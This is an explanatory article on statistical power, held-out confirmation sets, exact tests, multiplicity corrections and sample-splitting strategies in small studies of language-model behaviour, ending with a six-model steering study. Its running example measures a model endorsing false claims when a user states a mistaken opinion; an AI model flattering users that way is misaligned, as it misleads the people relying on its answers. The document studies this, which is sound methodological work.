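# Statistical power of held-out confirmation sets in small studies of AI model behaviour

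## What a held-out confirmation set is and how its power is calculated

A held-out confirmation set is a group of test items that a researcher sets aside before analysis and uses only to test claims already fixed. Researchers who study the behaviour of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, need such sets because they often do not know in advance what to look for. They notice a pattern in some of a model's answers and then need other answers to check it on. The confirmation set has fewer items than the whole study, so the test is more likely to miss a real effect. Statistical power is the probability that the test will detect such an effect, and a researcher can calculate it before running the test.

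In an example study, a researcher puts each of 100 prompts to a model twice, once as written and once with an added sentence in which the user states a mistaken opinion, and records whether the model endorses a false claim. She reads the answers to 20 of the prompts and notices that the added sentence seems to increase endorsements. Those 20 prompts are the exploration set, which many papers call the development set. The other 80, whose answers she has not read, are the confirmation set. The rise in endorsements on the 20 prompts is an in-sample estimate of the effect, because she first noticed the effect in those prompts. The rise on the 80 is the held-out, or out-of-sample, estimate. Pooling all 100 gives a full-sample estimate, which uses the most data but is still partly in-sample.

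### Why the exploration set cannot test its own pattern

A significance test starts from the null hypothesis that the two conditions do not differ. It gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. With a 5% threshold, a non-existent effect passes the test at most about one time in twenty, but only if the researcher chose the hypothesis without seeing the data. Suppose she compares the two conditions on 20 independent behaviours (agreeing, apologising, hedging, refusing and so on), the added sentence affects none of them, and she reports the behaviour with the strongest apparent effect. The chance that at least one behaviour passes at 5% is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If she then tests the behaviour she picked on 80 fresh prompts, it passes about 5% of the time.

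Selection also distorts the size of the effect. If the conditions give different outcomes on a fifth of the prompts, the difference measured on 20 prompts has a standard error of 10 percentage points, and the largest of 20 differences due purely to chance averages roughly 19 points. A stricter threshold could in principle correct the test, but the researcher would have to know how many patterns she had considered, and she has no such count after reading through answers. She doesn't need the count if she tests the pattern she chose on fresh items.

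A confirmation set resembles the test set in machine learning, where a training algorithm fits a model to one part of the data and the test set shows how well the fitted model does on the rest. In a behavioural study the model is already trained, and the researcher fits her own claim to the first 20 prompts. That claim may be a hypothesis, the wording of a label or a rule for coding answers. A test set also produces a score, which is still usable when it is a little noisy. A confirmation set is used to test for a difference, and with too few items the result will nearly always be "not significant", whether or not the difference exists. The two uses overlap when a second language model grades the answers, because somebody has to tune that grader on some of the data. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, observes that such systems rarely use separate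 data for tuning the grader and validating it.

### Power and the minimum detectable effect

The significance level, written α, is the false positive rate that the researcher accepts, usually 5%. The effect size here is the endorsement rate with the added sentence minus the rate without it. Power, written 1 − β, is the probability that the test detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. The minimum detectable effect (MDE) is the smallest true effect that a given design detects with a stated power, usually 80%.

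For a paired design, where both conditions use the same items, let D be the difference between the two outcomes on one item and σ_D its standard deviation. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the standard normal approximation:

$$\text{MDE} = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})\,\sigma_D}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The average difference over n items has a standard error of σ_D/√n. It is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.960 standard errors from zero. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true effect must be 0.842 standard errors beyond that threshold, or about 2.80 standard errors from zero.

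With yes/no outcomes, D is zero whenever both conditions give the same answer, so only discordant pairs, the items on which the outcomes differ, contribute to the variance. If p_disc is their share of all items, the variance of D is p_disc minus the square of the effect, which is close to p_disc when the effect is small. The MDE is then approximately 2.80 × √(p_disc/n), so it depends on the comparison being made as well as on n. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) makes this point about tests of video question answering. In that study, some changes to the system altered the outcome on only 2.5 to 7.5% of items. A gain of 3.0 points from such a change was more informative than a gain of 3.5 points from a change that altered more outcomes.

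Suppose 20% of the pairs in the example are discordant. The MDE is then 12.5 points for 100 prompts, 14.0 for 80 and 28.0 for 20. An effect cannot be larger than the share of prompts whose outcome changes, which here limits it to 20 points, so 20 prompts do not reach 80% power for any effect. The table gives the same calculation for other rates of discordance.

| Share of discordant pairs | MDE, n = 100 | MDE, n = 80 | MDE, n = 20 |
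|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.9 points | 9.9 points | out of reach |
| 20% | 12.5 points | 14.0 points | out of reach |
| 40% | 17.7 points | 19.8 points | 39.6 points |

When the MDE nearly equals the discordant share, as in the bottom right cell, an effect of that size would require almost every change to be in the same direction, and the approximation is rough.

Power falls gradually for effects smaller than the MDE. It is still about 50% for an effect 70% as large, so a test on the 80 prompts would detect a true effect of 10 points about half the time.

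General-purpose power calculators can lead users to underestimate the sample size needed for paired data. Kotawala gives the example of comparing 65% with 60% accuracy when the two models' results have a correlation of 0.30. This comparison requires 1,028 items. With three common tools, including G*Power, users got only 515 when they multiplied the tool's figure for independent samples by one minus the correlation, because the tool's figure includes the variance of only one condition.

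### Exact tests: McNemar and Fisher

The normal approximation is useful for planning, but small studies with yes/no outcomes usually test their results with the exact version of McNemar's test.

1. Sort the prompts into four groups: yes in both conditions, no in both, yes only with the added sentence, yes only without it.
2. Drop the first two groups, which show no difference between the conditions.
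3. Count the remaining discordant pairs, d, and note how many go in the more common direction.
4. Treat each discordant pair as the toss of a fair coin, which is what the null hypothesis implies. Compute the probability of a split at least this lopsided in that direction, and double it to allow for the other.

If all d discordant pairs go in the same direction, the p-value is 2 × 0.5^d. Five pairs give 0.063 and six give 0.031, so a result needs at least six discordant pairs to be significant at 5%. Six pairs are 7.5% of 80 prompts and 30% of 20 prompts. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) applies this rule to 60-task benchmarks for AI agents, where six changed tasks are a difference of 10 percentage points. With 60 tasks, the power to detect a true improvement of 3 points was 0.9%, and 80% power would require 280 tasks. Ten points is the smallest *observed* difference that can reach significance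 on 60 tasks, although the paper calls it a minimum detectable effect. If the true improvement is 10 points and no task gets worse, the power is about 56%.

Discordant pairs usually split between the two directions. If 16 of the 80 prompts give discordant pairs, a split of 12 to 4 gives p = 0.077 and a split of 13 to 3 gives p = 0.021, so one prompt can determine whether the result is significant. *Qistas* (2026), a preregistered protocol for fairness tests, includes a table of power by number of discordant pairs. With 9 discordant pairs, 80% power requires a true split of 91% to 9%. If the true split is 75% to 25%, the same power requires about 30 discordant pairs, which is 60% of a bank of 50 pairs. The protocol therefore runs its confirmatory tests on pooled data, and for any slice with fewer than 25 pairs it reports an interval without a test.

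The exact test is also slightly conservative because its p-values can take only certain discrete values, so its false positive rate is usually below 5%. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 items, designed for a power of 0.80, the exact test had a median power of 0.76, compared with 0.79 for the ordinary version.

Researchers use Fisher's exact test when the two conditions run on different prompts, so there are no pairs, or when they compare two groups of prompts within one condition, such as medical and legal questions. The test takes the two-by-two table of groups and outcomes, holds its row and column totals fixed, and assumes the yes answers fall at random. It then adds up the probabilities of all tables that are no more likely than the observed one. With 40 prompts in each group, 8 yes answers against 2 give p = 0.087, even though the rates are 20% and 5%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova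 (2025) note in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that confidence intervals from Fisher's test never fall below their stated coverage but tend to be too wide, especially in small samples. To help explain this, they cite an old result that the test matches a Bayesian analysis that starts by assuming one model is perfect and the other always fails.

### Testing several claims at once

A researcher who tests several claims on the confirmation set faces the 64% problem again on a smaller scale, and needs a multiplicity correction, which is a stricter threshold that allows for the number of tests. The simplest is Bonferroni's, which divides 5% by the number of claims. Holm's correction also keeps the chance of even one false positive among all the claims at or below 5%, but loses less power. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the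 next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, until one fails. That claim and all those after it count as not confirmed. For example, if four claims have p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.045, the first passes at 0.0125 and the second at 0.0167, but the third is above 0.025, so Holm's correction confirms two claims where Bonferroni's would confirm one.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction controls the expected share of false positives among the claims that pass, which is a weaker guarantee than Holm's. The researcher sorts the p-values in the same way and compares the k-th smallest with 0.05 × k/m. She finds the largest k for which the p-value is at or below its threshold, and accepts that claim and every claim with a smaller p-value. In the example the thresholds are 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05. The fourth p-value, 0.045, is below 0.05, so all four claims pass. The guarantee holds for independent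 tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a long list of candidates in which a few wrong entries do little harm, while Holm is safer for a handful of claims that each need to be reliable. Either way, the researcher has to fix the list of claims before she sees any p-values.

Both corrections reduce power. With four claims, Holm's first threshold is 0.0125, and McNemar's test needs eight discordant pairs, all in the same direction, to meet it, compared with six for a single claim. Kotawala calculated that a Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons multiplies the required number of items by 2.11, which is an upper limit for Holm's correction. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, the minimum detectable effect at n = 100 rose from 0.28 standard deviations for a single test to between 0.43 and 0.50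 under Holm's correction for its large families of comparisons. A behavioural study that tests many claims and looks for small effects needs far more than 80 items. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a search for biases that models do not mention in their reasoning, used McNemar's test with Bonferroni's correction on 766 to 2,500 input pairs per comparison and detected effects that averaged 3.4 points.

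### Power analysis for language models since 2020

The tests are decades old, but few researchers in natural language processing calculated power before Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) examined the field's standard benchmarks in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. On the three smallest test sets in GLUE, a popular collection of language tasks, reported improvements were smaller than the MDE. One of these sets, WNLI, had 147 items and an MDE of 5.26 points, while claimed improvements averaged 1.72 points. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the past comparisons they collected had adequate power. They calculated power by simulation, which works even for designs that no formula fits. In each simulation, they assumed an effect and a rate of agreement between the two models, generated thousands of artificial datasets, ran the intended test on each, and counted how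 often the result was significant in the right direction.

Card and colleagues also stressed that low power inflates the effects that reach significance. In their illustration, 65% of people prefer one of two systems. A sample of 100 people detects this preference more than 80% of the time, while a sample of 25 detects it about 30% of the time. The significant samples of 25 greatly overstate the preference, because only an exaggerated result can reach significance at that size. In a confirmation set, the held-out estimate is free of selection if the researcher reports it whatever the outcome, but readers who attend only to the claims that passed will still see inflated effects.

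A power calculation needs an assumed effect and an assumed rate of discordance. Researchers can estimate the discordance rate from the exploration set. For SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark, Card and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between the agreement rates of pairs of models on validation data and on test data. The assumed effect should be the smallest one that would matter for the claim. Selection has inflated the effect observed on the exploration set, so using it would overestimate power. Power calculated afterwards from the effect observed on the confirmation set only restates the p-value.

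Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, carried the subject over to current language models, whose answers vary from one run to the next. He treats the items as a random sample from a large unseen population of possible items and separates two sources of noise:

$$n = \left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta}}{\delta}\right)^2 \left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}{K}\right)$$

Here δ is the effect to detect, and ω² is the variance between items of the true difference between models (or conditions) A and B. The terms σ_A² and σ_B² measure the randomness of single answers, and their effect shrinks when the researcher samples K answers per item from each model. In Miller's example, with ω² = 1/9 and no answer noise, detecting 3 points takes about 969 items. Miller's formula already assumes a paired analysis and subtracts the covariance between the two models, although Kotawala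 describes it as a formula for unpaired data. Kotawala also reports that paired tests need fewer items by a median factor of 2.15, which is a fair measure of what pairing saves.

Much of the work since then has applied these calculations to existing benchmarks. Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) published an MDE for each of the 35 medical benchmarks in their MedHELM suite, ranging from 0.007 to 0.092 on scales that mostly run from 0 to 1. Kotawala found that 11 of 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard had too few items for 80% power to detect a gap of the size displayed. In *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) studied the easier question of how often a small subset ranks two models in the same order as the full benchmark. No method of choosing a 10-item subset could reliably rank models 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice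 benchmark, and models of similar strength often required 250 items.

The advice on confidence intervals has changed more. Miller recommends intervals based on the central limit theorem, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Bowyer and colleagues argue that this method fails below a few hundred items. In their simulations with 100 items, these nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time, and less often with smaller samples. If a model never shows the behaviour in the sample, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies certainty that it never will. For a single rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson score interval or a simple Bayesian interval. For 0 events in 80 prompts, Wilson's interval runs from 0 to 4.6%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that Wilson's coverage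 is mostly within 2.5 percentage points of the nominal 95%, though it recommends the slightly more conservative Agresti–Coull interval.

For the difference between two paired conditions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that models the pairing. Arawjo warns against using bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed data, for fewer than 100 items, and his software reports no statistics for fewer than 15. Kotawala recommends a paired bootstrap but checked it on samples of 500, so the two recommendations do not really conflict. By these standards, the 80 prompts in the example need small-sample methods. The 20 exploration prompts exceed Arawjo's minimum of 15 but fall short of the 25 pairs that *Qistas* requires for a test.

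Once the confirmation set is fixed, the researcher cannot add prompts to it, but she can ask the model each one several times. In an example of Miller's with 198 items, going from one answer per item to ten cuts the MDE from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Under the same assumptions, the MDE for 80 prompts falls from 20.9 to 11.9 points, and no number of repeats would bring it below 10.4, because the differences between prompts remain. The analysis must then use the average for each prompt, because counting 800 answers as 800 independent observations would make the uncertainty look much too small.

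While a study is still being planned, adding new items usually reduces error more than repeating existing ones. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compared ways of allocating a fixed number of model calls on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where differences between items made up 80% of the variance. Asking every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a planned allocation, which sampled more items first. If only repeats are possible, they can be divided unevenly among the items. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) proposes a short first round to find the items whose answers vary most, then giving those items most of the remaining calls. New items help less if they are near-copies of old ones. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found that the score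 on 100 mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from its own template, and 9.2 points when all 100 came from ten templates.

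## How much power is lost by splitting the data

### One claim fixed in advance

Suppose first that the researcher knew her claim before she saw any data, so that a split gains her nothing. Her two-sided test on all n items has 80% power at the 5% level, which means that the true effect lies 2.80 standard errors from zero. If she tests only a held-out share h of the items, the standard error grows by a factor of 1/√h, and the same effect lies only 2.80 × √h standard errors from zero. The power is then

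$$\text{power}(h) \approx \Phi\left(2.80\sqrt{h} - 1.96\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With h = 0.8 the effect is 2.51 standard errors from zero, 0.55 beyond the threshold, and Φ(0.55) is 71%.

| Share held out | Effect in standard errors | Power | MDE relative to the full sample | Same loss as a Bonferroni correction for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
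| 100% | 2.80 | 80% | 1.00 | 1 claim |
| 80% | 2.51 | 71% | 1.12 | 2 claims |
| 50% | 1.98 | 51% | 1.41 | 9 claims |
| 20% | 1.25 | 24% | 2.24 | about 110 claims |

The last column compares splitting the data with listing several claims in advance and testing them all on the full sample. Holding out half the data to test one claim reduces power as much as correcting for nine claims tested on the full sample.

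Studies with high power lose proportionally less of it. A test with 95% power on the full sample has 90% power with four fifths of the items held out and 72% with half. A test with 50% power on the full sample falls to 42% and 28%, respectively.

A one-sided test on the held-out items recovers the loss only if the researcher already knows the direction of the effect. In that case, with 80% of the items held out, its power is 81%, because its threshold is only 1.645 standard errors. If she takes the direction from the other 20% of the items, she gets it wrong about one time in ten, and her overall power is 72%, hardly better than with the two-sided test.

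### When the data also choose the claim

Researchers usually split their data because they do not yet have a claim. The split then reduces power twice, since the exploration set is also smaller than the full sample and may point to the wrong pattern. David Cox analysed an idealised version of this problem in 1975. There are m candidate effects, each measured on r independent observations with a known variance, and only one of them is real. The researcher holds out a share h of the observations, picks the effect with the largest mean among the rest, and tests that effect alone on the held-out observations with a one-sided test. Vovk (2020), in *A note on data splitting with e-values*, reproduces Cox's formula for the probability that she picks the real effect and also confirms it:

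$$\text{P(pick and confirm)} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\phi\left(x-\Delta\sqrt{1-h}\right)\Phi(x)^{m-1}\,dx \;\times\; \Phi\left(\Delta\sqrt{h}-z_{1-\alpha}\right)$$

Here Δ is the size of the real effect in standard errors on the full data, which is 2.80 in the case above. The function φ is the standard normal density, and the z term is the one-sided critical value, which is 2.33 for a 1% test. The integral is the probability that the real effect has the largest of the m means in the exploration set. The last factor is the power of the test on the held-out observations. A larger exploration set raises the integral and lowers that power.

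Cox compared the split with what he called an exact test, which takes the largest mean in the full data and corrects for having looked at m of them. With ten candidates and an overall level of 1%, the largest mean needs a p-value of about 0.001. These are some of his results at the 1% level:

| m | Δ | 80% held out | 60% held out | 40% held out | Exact test, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
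| 2 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.091 | 0.094 | 0.076 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.998 |

In the row for ten candidates and Δ = 4, an exploration set with 20% of the data picks the real effect 60% of the time, and the held-out test then confirms it with 89% power. With 60% of the data used for exploration, the figures are 92% and 58%. Both splits therefore give about a 53% chance of finding and confirming the effect. The best of the three splits uses a share of the data for exploration between 20% and 60%.

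Vovk summarises Cox's result as an efficiency of about 80%. If efficiency means the power of the best split divided by that of the exact test, it ranges from 67% to 96% in the rows above. The loss is fairly small because the search also reduces the exact test's power, by requiring a stricter threshold. But the exact test works only if the researcher knows m.

Cox's formula gives a less encouraging result for the example with 100 prompts. Suppose the added sentence affects one of 20 behaviours, by enough to give 80% power in a single two-sided test on all the prompts. A researcher who explores with 20 prompts picks the right behaviour only 30% of the time. With a one-sided 5% test on the other 80, the probability of finding and confirming the effect is 24%. An even split raises it to 35%, and the exact test on all 100 prompts gives about 50%. The normal approximation is rough for 20 yes/no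 outcomes, but the 20–80 split clearly loses most of its power in the exploration step.

### How much to hold out

The best share to hold out therefore depends on how much the researcher needs to learn from the exploration set. Anderson and Magruder (2017), in *Split-Sample Strategies for Avoiding False Discoveries*, give two answers for field experiments in economics. Their benchmark is a preanalysis plan, in which the researcher registers all her hypotheses before collecting data and tests them on the full sample with a multiplicity correction.

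In Anderson and Magruder's first setting, all the hypotheses are equally plausible and equally interesting. The best split uses only 15% of the data for exploration and yields about 90% as many rejections as the optimal preregistered plan. The researcher carries forward to the confirmation set every hypothesis with an exploration t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) above 0.2 in either direction, which rules out very few. The exploration set is mainly used to choose the direction of each one-sided test. In a simplified version with 20 hypotheses, they found that the best exploration share is zero if the researcher carries every hypothesis forward and uses two-sided tests.

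The second setting is a hybrid plan. The researcher preregisters the hypotheses she considers likely or important and tests them on all the data. She explores the remaining long shots on 35% of the data and carries forward to the confirmation set only those with a t-statistic above about 1.6. Most long shots are false leads, and each one she carries forward tightens the correction for every other test, including the preregistered ones, so screening is worth some data in this setting. A strict screen needs a larger exploration set, because a real effect would otherwise often fail it. Power was nearly the same for any exploration share between 30% and 40%.

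Fafchamps and Labonne (2017), working independently, favoured an even split with a t-statistic threshold of 1.96. In their comparisons, this design had more power than an even split with lower thresholds, or exploration shares of 30% and 70% with the same threshold. Anderson and Magruder point out that Fafchamps and Labonne never lowered the share and the threshold together. In Anderson and Magruder's simplified example, an exploration share of 26% with a threshold of 1 had 39% more power than an even split with a threshold of 2. They also calculate that with 20 hypotheses and an expected full-sample t-statistic of 2.5, a preregistered plan has about 2.2 times the power of the even split. Fafchamps and Labonne's design does well when the expected t-statistics are very large or when exploration turns up many hypotheses that nobody would have preregistered.

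Yin and Small (2026), in *Optimal Sample Splitting for Observational Studies*, chose the held-out share by simulation. The researcher takes real responses from the control group, adds artificial effects to some outcomes, tries every split from 1% to 99%, and keeps the one that detects the most effects. They recommend holding out about 60% of the data when the aim is to avoid even one false positive, and about 90% when it is to control the expected share of false positives. They screen outcomes with a Bonferroni correction for the first aim and the more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg correction for the second, so the recommendations probably differ for the same reason as in Anderson and Magruder's work. Power again changed very little near the best share.

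In Yin and Small's simulations with 1,000 outcomes, 200 matched pairs and no hidden bias, a Bonferroni correction on the full sample had a power of 0.350, compared with 0.307 for the best split with the same guarantee. The method that controls the share of false positives reached 0.534, but Yin and Small did not compare it with a full-sample test under the same weaker guarantee. The simulations therefore do not show that a well-chosen split beats a full-sample test in a randomised comparison. Splits were more useful when the analysis had to allow for unmeasured differences between the groups, which is not a concern for a researcher who adds the sentence to each prompt herself.

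All these recommendations are for confirming effects. *Evaluating A/B Testing Methodologies via Sample Splitting* (2025) is about evaluating methods for analysing experiments. It recommends running each method on more than half the data, so that its measured performance is closer to its performance on the full sample.

The two economic settings give a rule for small behavioural studies. A researcher who has a short list of plausible claims and only needs to settle details such as direction or wording can explore on 10 to 15% of the items. A researcher who expects to discard most of what she finds should explore on about 35%.

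### Different splits give different answers

Cox objected to random splits because two researchers can apply the same method to the same data and reach different conclusions. Suppose the full data give an effect of 2.80 standard errors (p = 0.005). If a fraction h of the items is held out, the held-out result averages 2.80 × √h standard errors across random splits, with a standard deviation of √(1 − h). With 80% of the items held out, about 89% of splits give a significant two-sided result. With half held out, only 51% do, so two researchers with identical data would disagree on significance about half the time.

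Vovk simulated Cox's setting with two candidate effects. He generated ten datasets and split each at random 100 times, with 60% held out. With Δ = 4, most p-values were below 1%, so the choice of split rarely mattered. With Δ = 2, significance depended strongly on the split. *Multicarving for high-dimensional post-selection inference* (2020) calls this dependence a "p-value lottery".

One reply is to split many times and combine the results. Combining p-values by their mean or median costs a factor of 2, so the researcher would have to double the median p-value. Vovk proposes e-values instead. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, so large values count against the null. In Cox's setting, let a be the mean of the chosen effect in the exploration set, b its mean in the held-out set and σ the standard error of b. Vovk's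 e-value is

$$e = \exp\left(\frac{ab}{\sigma^2} - \frac{a^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The exploration set gives an estimate, a, of the size of the effect, and the held-out set, which gives its own estimate, b, is used to test it. The e-value is the likelihood of b if the true effect equals a, divided by its likelihood if there is no effect. The average of several e-values is also an e-value, even when they come from overlapping splits, so the researcher can average over many random splits until the result hardly depends on which splits were drawn.

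Using e-values also reduces power. The standard conversion from an e-value e to a p-value is 1/e, so a guaranteed 5% error rate requires an e-value of at least 20. Vovk uses a looser rule of thumb from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, which equates a p-value of 0.05 with an e-value of about 3.2 but does not guarantee the error rate. With 80 held-out prompts and the effect from the first example, a single e-value has a 52% chance of reaching 20 even if the parameter a equals the true effect, while the ordinary two-sided test has 71% power.

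Both ways of combining splits also require the researcher to repeat the selection on every split. That is easy if a program picks the largest mean. But a researcher who noticed a pattern by reading 20 answers cannot read another 20 without being influenced by the first. Her practical option is to draw one split at random before looking at any answers, record how she drew it, and keep to it. Her result will still depend on which split she happened to draw, but she cannot choose the most favourable one.

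### Reusing the exploration data

A split also wastes information, because the exploration data usually contain more evidence about the claim than was used up in choosing it. In *Optimal Inference After Model Selection*, Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2014) proposed a method called data carving to recover this evidence. Their guiding principle is that a test must be valid given that the researcher decided to run it.

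"Optimal Inference After Model Selection" gives the example of scientists who measure many quantities, each with a standard error of 1, and test only those whose estimates are more than 1 from zero. When a tested quantity's true value is zero, the usual threshold of 1.96 gives a false positive 16% of the time. Raising the threshold to 2.41 brings the rate back to 5%. Data carving applies the same kind of correction to a split dataset. It tests the claim on the exploration and confirmation sets together, and compares the result with what chance would produce among datasets whose exploration set led to the same claim.

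The gain from carving depends on the size of the exploration set. Suppose the researcher tests a behaviour only if its effect in the exploration set is more than one standard error above zero, and the true effect is again 2.80 standard errors on all 100 prompts. If 20 prompts are used for exploration, the estimated effect on the full data has to exceed 2.19 standard errors to pass the carved test, rather than the usual one-sided 1.645. Among behaviours that pass the screen, the carved test has about 83% power, compared with 81% for the split test, which is one-sided and uses only the other 80 prompts. If 50 prompts are used for exploration, the carved test has about 76% power and the split test 63%.

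Published comparisons also favour carving over splitting. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) works through a similar two-sample case, in which carving rejects strictly more often than splitting at the same error rate. In simulations for *Carving model-free inference* (2018), where the fresh data were about a third the size of the exploration data, carved confidence intervals were 22 to 38% shorter on average than those from splitting. Statisticians call splitting inadmissible, which means some other procedure is never worse and sometimes better. *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference* (2022) finds that carving is also inadmissible when the aim is to avoid even one false positive.

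Few behavioural studies could use these methods. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) note in *Inference conditional on selection* that standard statistical tools do not work for carving, because carving uses the exploration data in both stages, and that software is not readily available. With a split, the researcher can explore in any way she likes and then run an ordinary test. Carving needs a selection rule that she can write down, such as "above one standard error", so she cannot use it if she chose a pattern because it stood out when she read the answers. Bi, Markovic and colleagues (2017), in *Inferactive data analysis*, allow several rounds of exploration, but the analyst has to declare every query, and each additional query leaves less information for the test.

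Even where a rule exists, the more elaborate methods can be fragile. D'Alessandro and Thoresen (2025), in *Methods of Selective Inference for Linear Mixed Models*, compared several of them on clustered data, such as repeated measurements of the same patients. Plain splitting was the most reliable as the number of variables grew, provided that each cluster stayed on one side of the split. With a small exploration set, carving would add only a few percentage points of power, which is rarely worth the trouble.

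### Preregistered tests and new prompts

A researcher can often avoid the loss by preregistering a full-sample test, because many hypotheses about language models are easy to anticipate. For example, a researcher might expect a model to endorse more false claims when the user states a mistaken opinion. Preregistering that hypothesis would allow a test on all 100 prompts with 80% power, instead of a test on 80 prompts with 71% power.

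The advantage of preregistering claims and testing them on all the data shrinks as the list of claims grows. The median plan that Anderson and Magruder collected from a registry of economic experiments in 2014 contained 128 tests. A Bonferroni correction for 128 claims would reduce power from 80% to 23%, slightly less than the power of a single claim tested on a held-out fifth of the data. The researcher also cannot preregister a pattern that nobody expected. The hybrid plan deals with both problems. She tests the few claims she can anticipate on all the data and sets aside a confirmation set for whatever else she finds, with one correction that covers all the tests.

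She can also use all the existing prompts for exploration and write new ones for the test. Anderson and Magruder note that in a field experiment, a larger sample is expensive while an additional outcome costs little. In a study of a language model, a new prompt may take a few minutes to write and two calls to the model, though it is more expensive if experts have to write the prompts or people have to grade the answers.

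Testing on new prompts also improves the search, because the researcher can explore on all 100 original prompts. In the example with 20 behaviours, she then picks the right behaviour 80% of the time instead of 30%. A one-sided test on 100 new prompts has 88% power, so her chance of finding and confirming the effect is 70%, compared with 24% for the 20–80 split and 35% for the even split. This takes twice as many prompts. If she had listed all 20 behaviours in advance, an exact test on the 200 prompts would have reached about 87%, but without such a list, new prompts are the best of these options. She can also choose how many new prompts to collect. For a single two-sided test of the same effect, 100 give 80% power and 134 give 90%.

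New prompts also make the result easier to believe. Readers of a split-sample study have to trust that the researcher did not look at the held-out data. In field experiments, the firm that collects the data can withhold part of it until the researcher has registered her claims. In a model study, she can publish her claims before the new prompts exist.

However, the new prompts must resemble the old ones. If they differ in topic or difficulty, a failed test could mean either that the pattern was due to chance or that it does not extend to the new kind of prompt. A researcher who already believes in a pattern may write prompts that bring it out, so it is safer to draw them from the original source or have someone who does not know the claim write them. The model must also be the same version, which is impossible if the developer has withdrawn it. Some collections are also finite, such as a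 set of real conversations or the questions on an exam. In those cases, the researcher has to choose between a split and a preregistered test before reading any answers.

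## A six-model study whose labels came from the first 20 items

Researchers can preregister a hypothesis only if they can name the behaviour in advance. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) compared how six language models respond when a prompt pushes them against their trained values. With no ready list of possible responses, Jalal-Kamali took the labels from the models' answers to the first 20 items in each category, and later repeated the analysis on the other 80.

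The models were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3.7-Max and Llama 3.3 70B, each from a different developer. Every item pairs a base prompt with a "steered" version that adds an instruction. There are 100 items in each of three main categories:

- Values-conflict. One base prompt asks the model to comfort a friend whose father has died, and the steered version asks it to be excessively cheerful.
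- Reasoning-elicitation. One base prompt asks for help in deciding whether to call an ex, and the steered version asks the model to set out its reasoning first.
- Reasoning-suppression. One base prompt asks what to do after missing an important deadline, and the steered version asks for a strictly pragmatic answer that leaves out ethics.

A language model suggested patterns in the responses to the first 20 items, and the author kept those the responses supported. These patterns became a fixed set of labels for each category. In reasoning-suppression, for example, "refusal-override" means the model rejects the instruction and withholds the tactical advice. "Comply-with-explicit-challenge" means it gives the advice but openly objects to the instruction. The study counts both as resistance.

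All six models then judged every response, using a prompt that did not say which model had written it. The final label was the most common choice among the five models that had not written the response. Comparing 15 pairs of models on 22 combinations of label and condition required 330 McNemar tests, of which 124 were significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction at 5%.

### Why the first 20 items are in-sample

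The study compares every pair of models on every label, so the author did not use the first 20 items to choose most of these tests. Those items are still in-sample because the labels came from them.

*How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2018) describes two problems with writing a codebook from the same documents that a study then measures. The first is that the outcome for one document depends on the other documents. In the paper's example, treated people talk about morals or polarisation and untreated people talk about taxes or immigration, so the categories the researcher writes depend on who happened to receive the treatment. Similarly, the six-model study has a label for declining to disclose reasoning while still answering, because GPT-5 did this in the first 20 items. Without those responses, the same behaviour on a later item would have received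 a different label.

The second problem is overfitting, which can happen even if the researcher is not looking for significant results. Writing a good codebook involves rereading the documents and adjusting the categories, and each adjustment makes it fit those documents better. The definition of GPT-5's label lists typical phrases for judges to look for, which fit the responses they came from but may fit later responses less well.

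Rare behaviours are also over-represented in the first 20 items. If a model shows a behaviour on 2% of prompts, the chance of seeing it at least once in 20 responses is 33%. The author can write a label for it only if it appears, and its rate in those 20 responses is then at least 5%.

To avoid both problems, Egami and colleagues recommend a random split, by default into equal halves, because writing the codebook on more documents allows finer coding rules. In *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text*, Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal (2025) also call for a split when a language model suggests the categories, and for human labels to validate the substantive claims.

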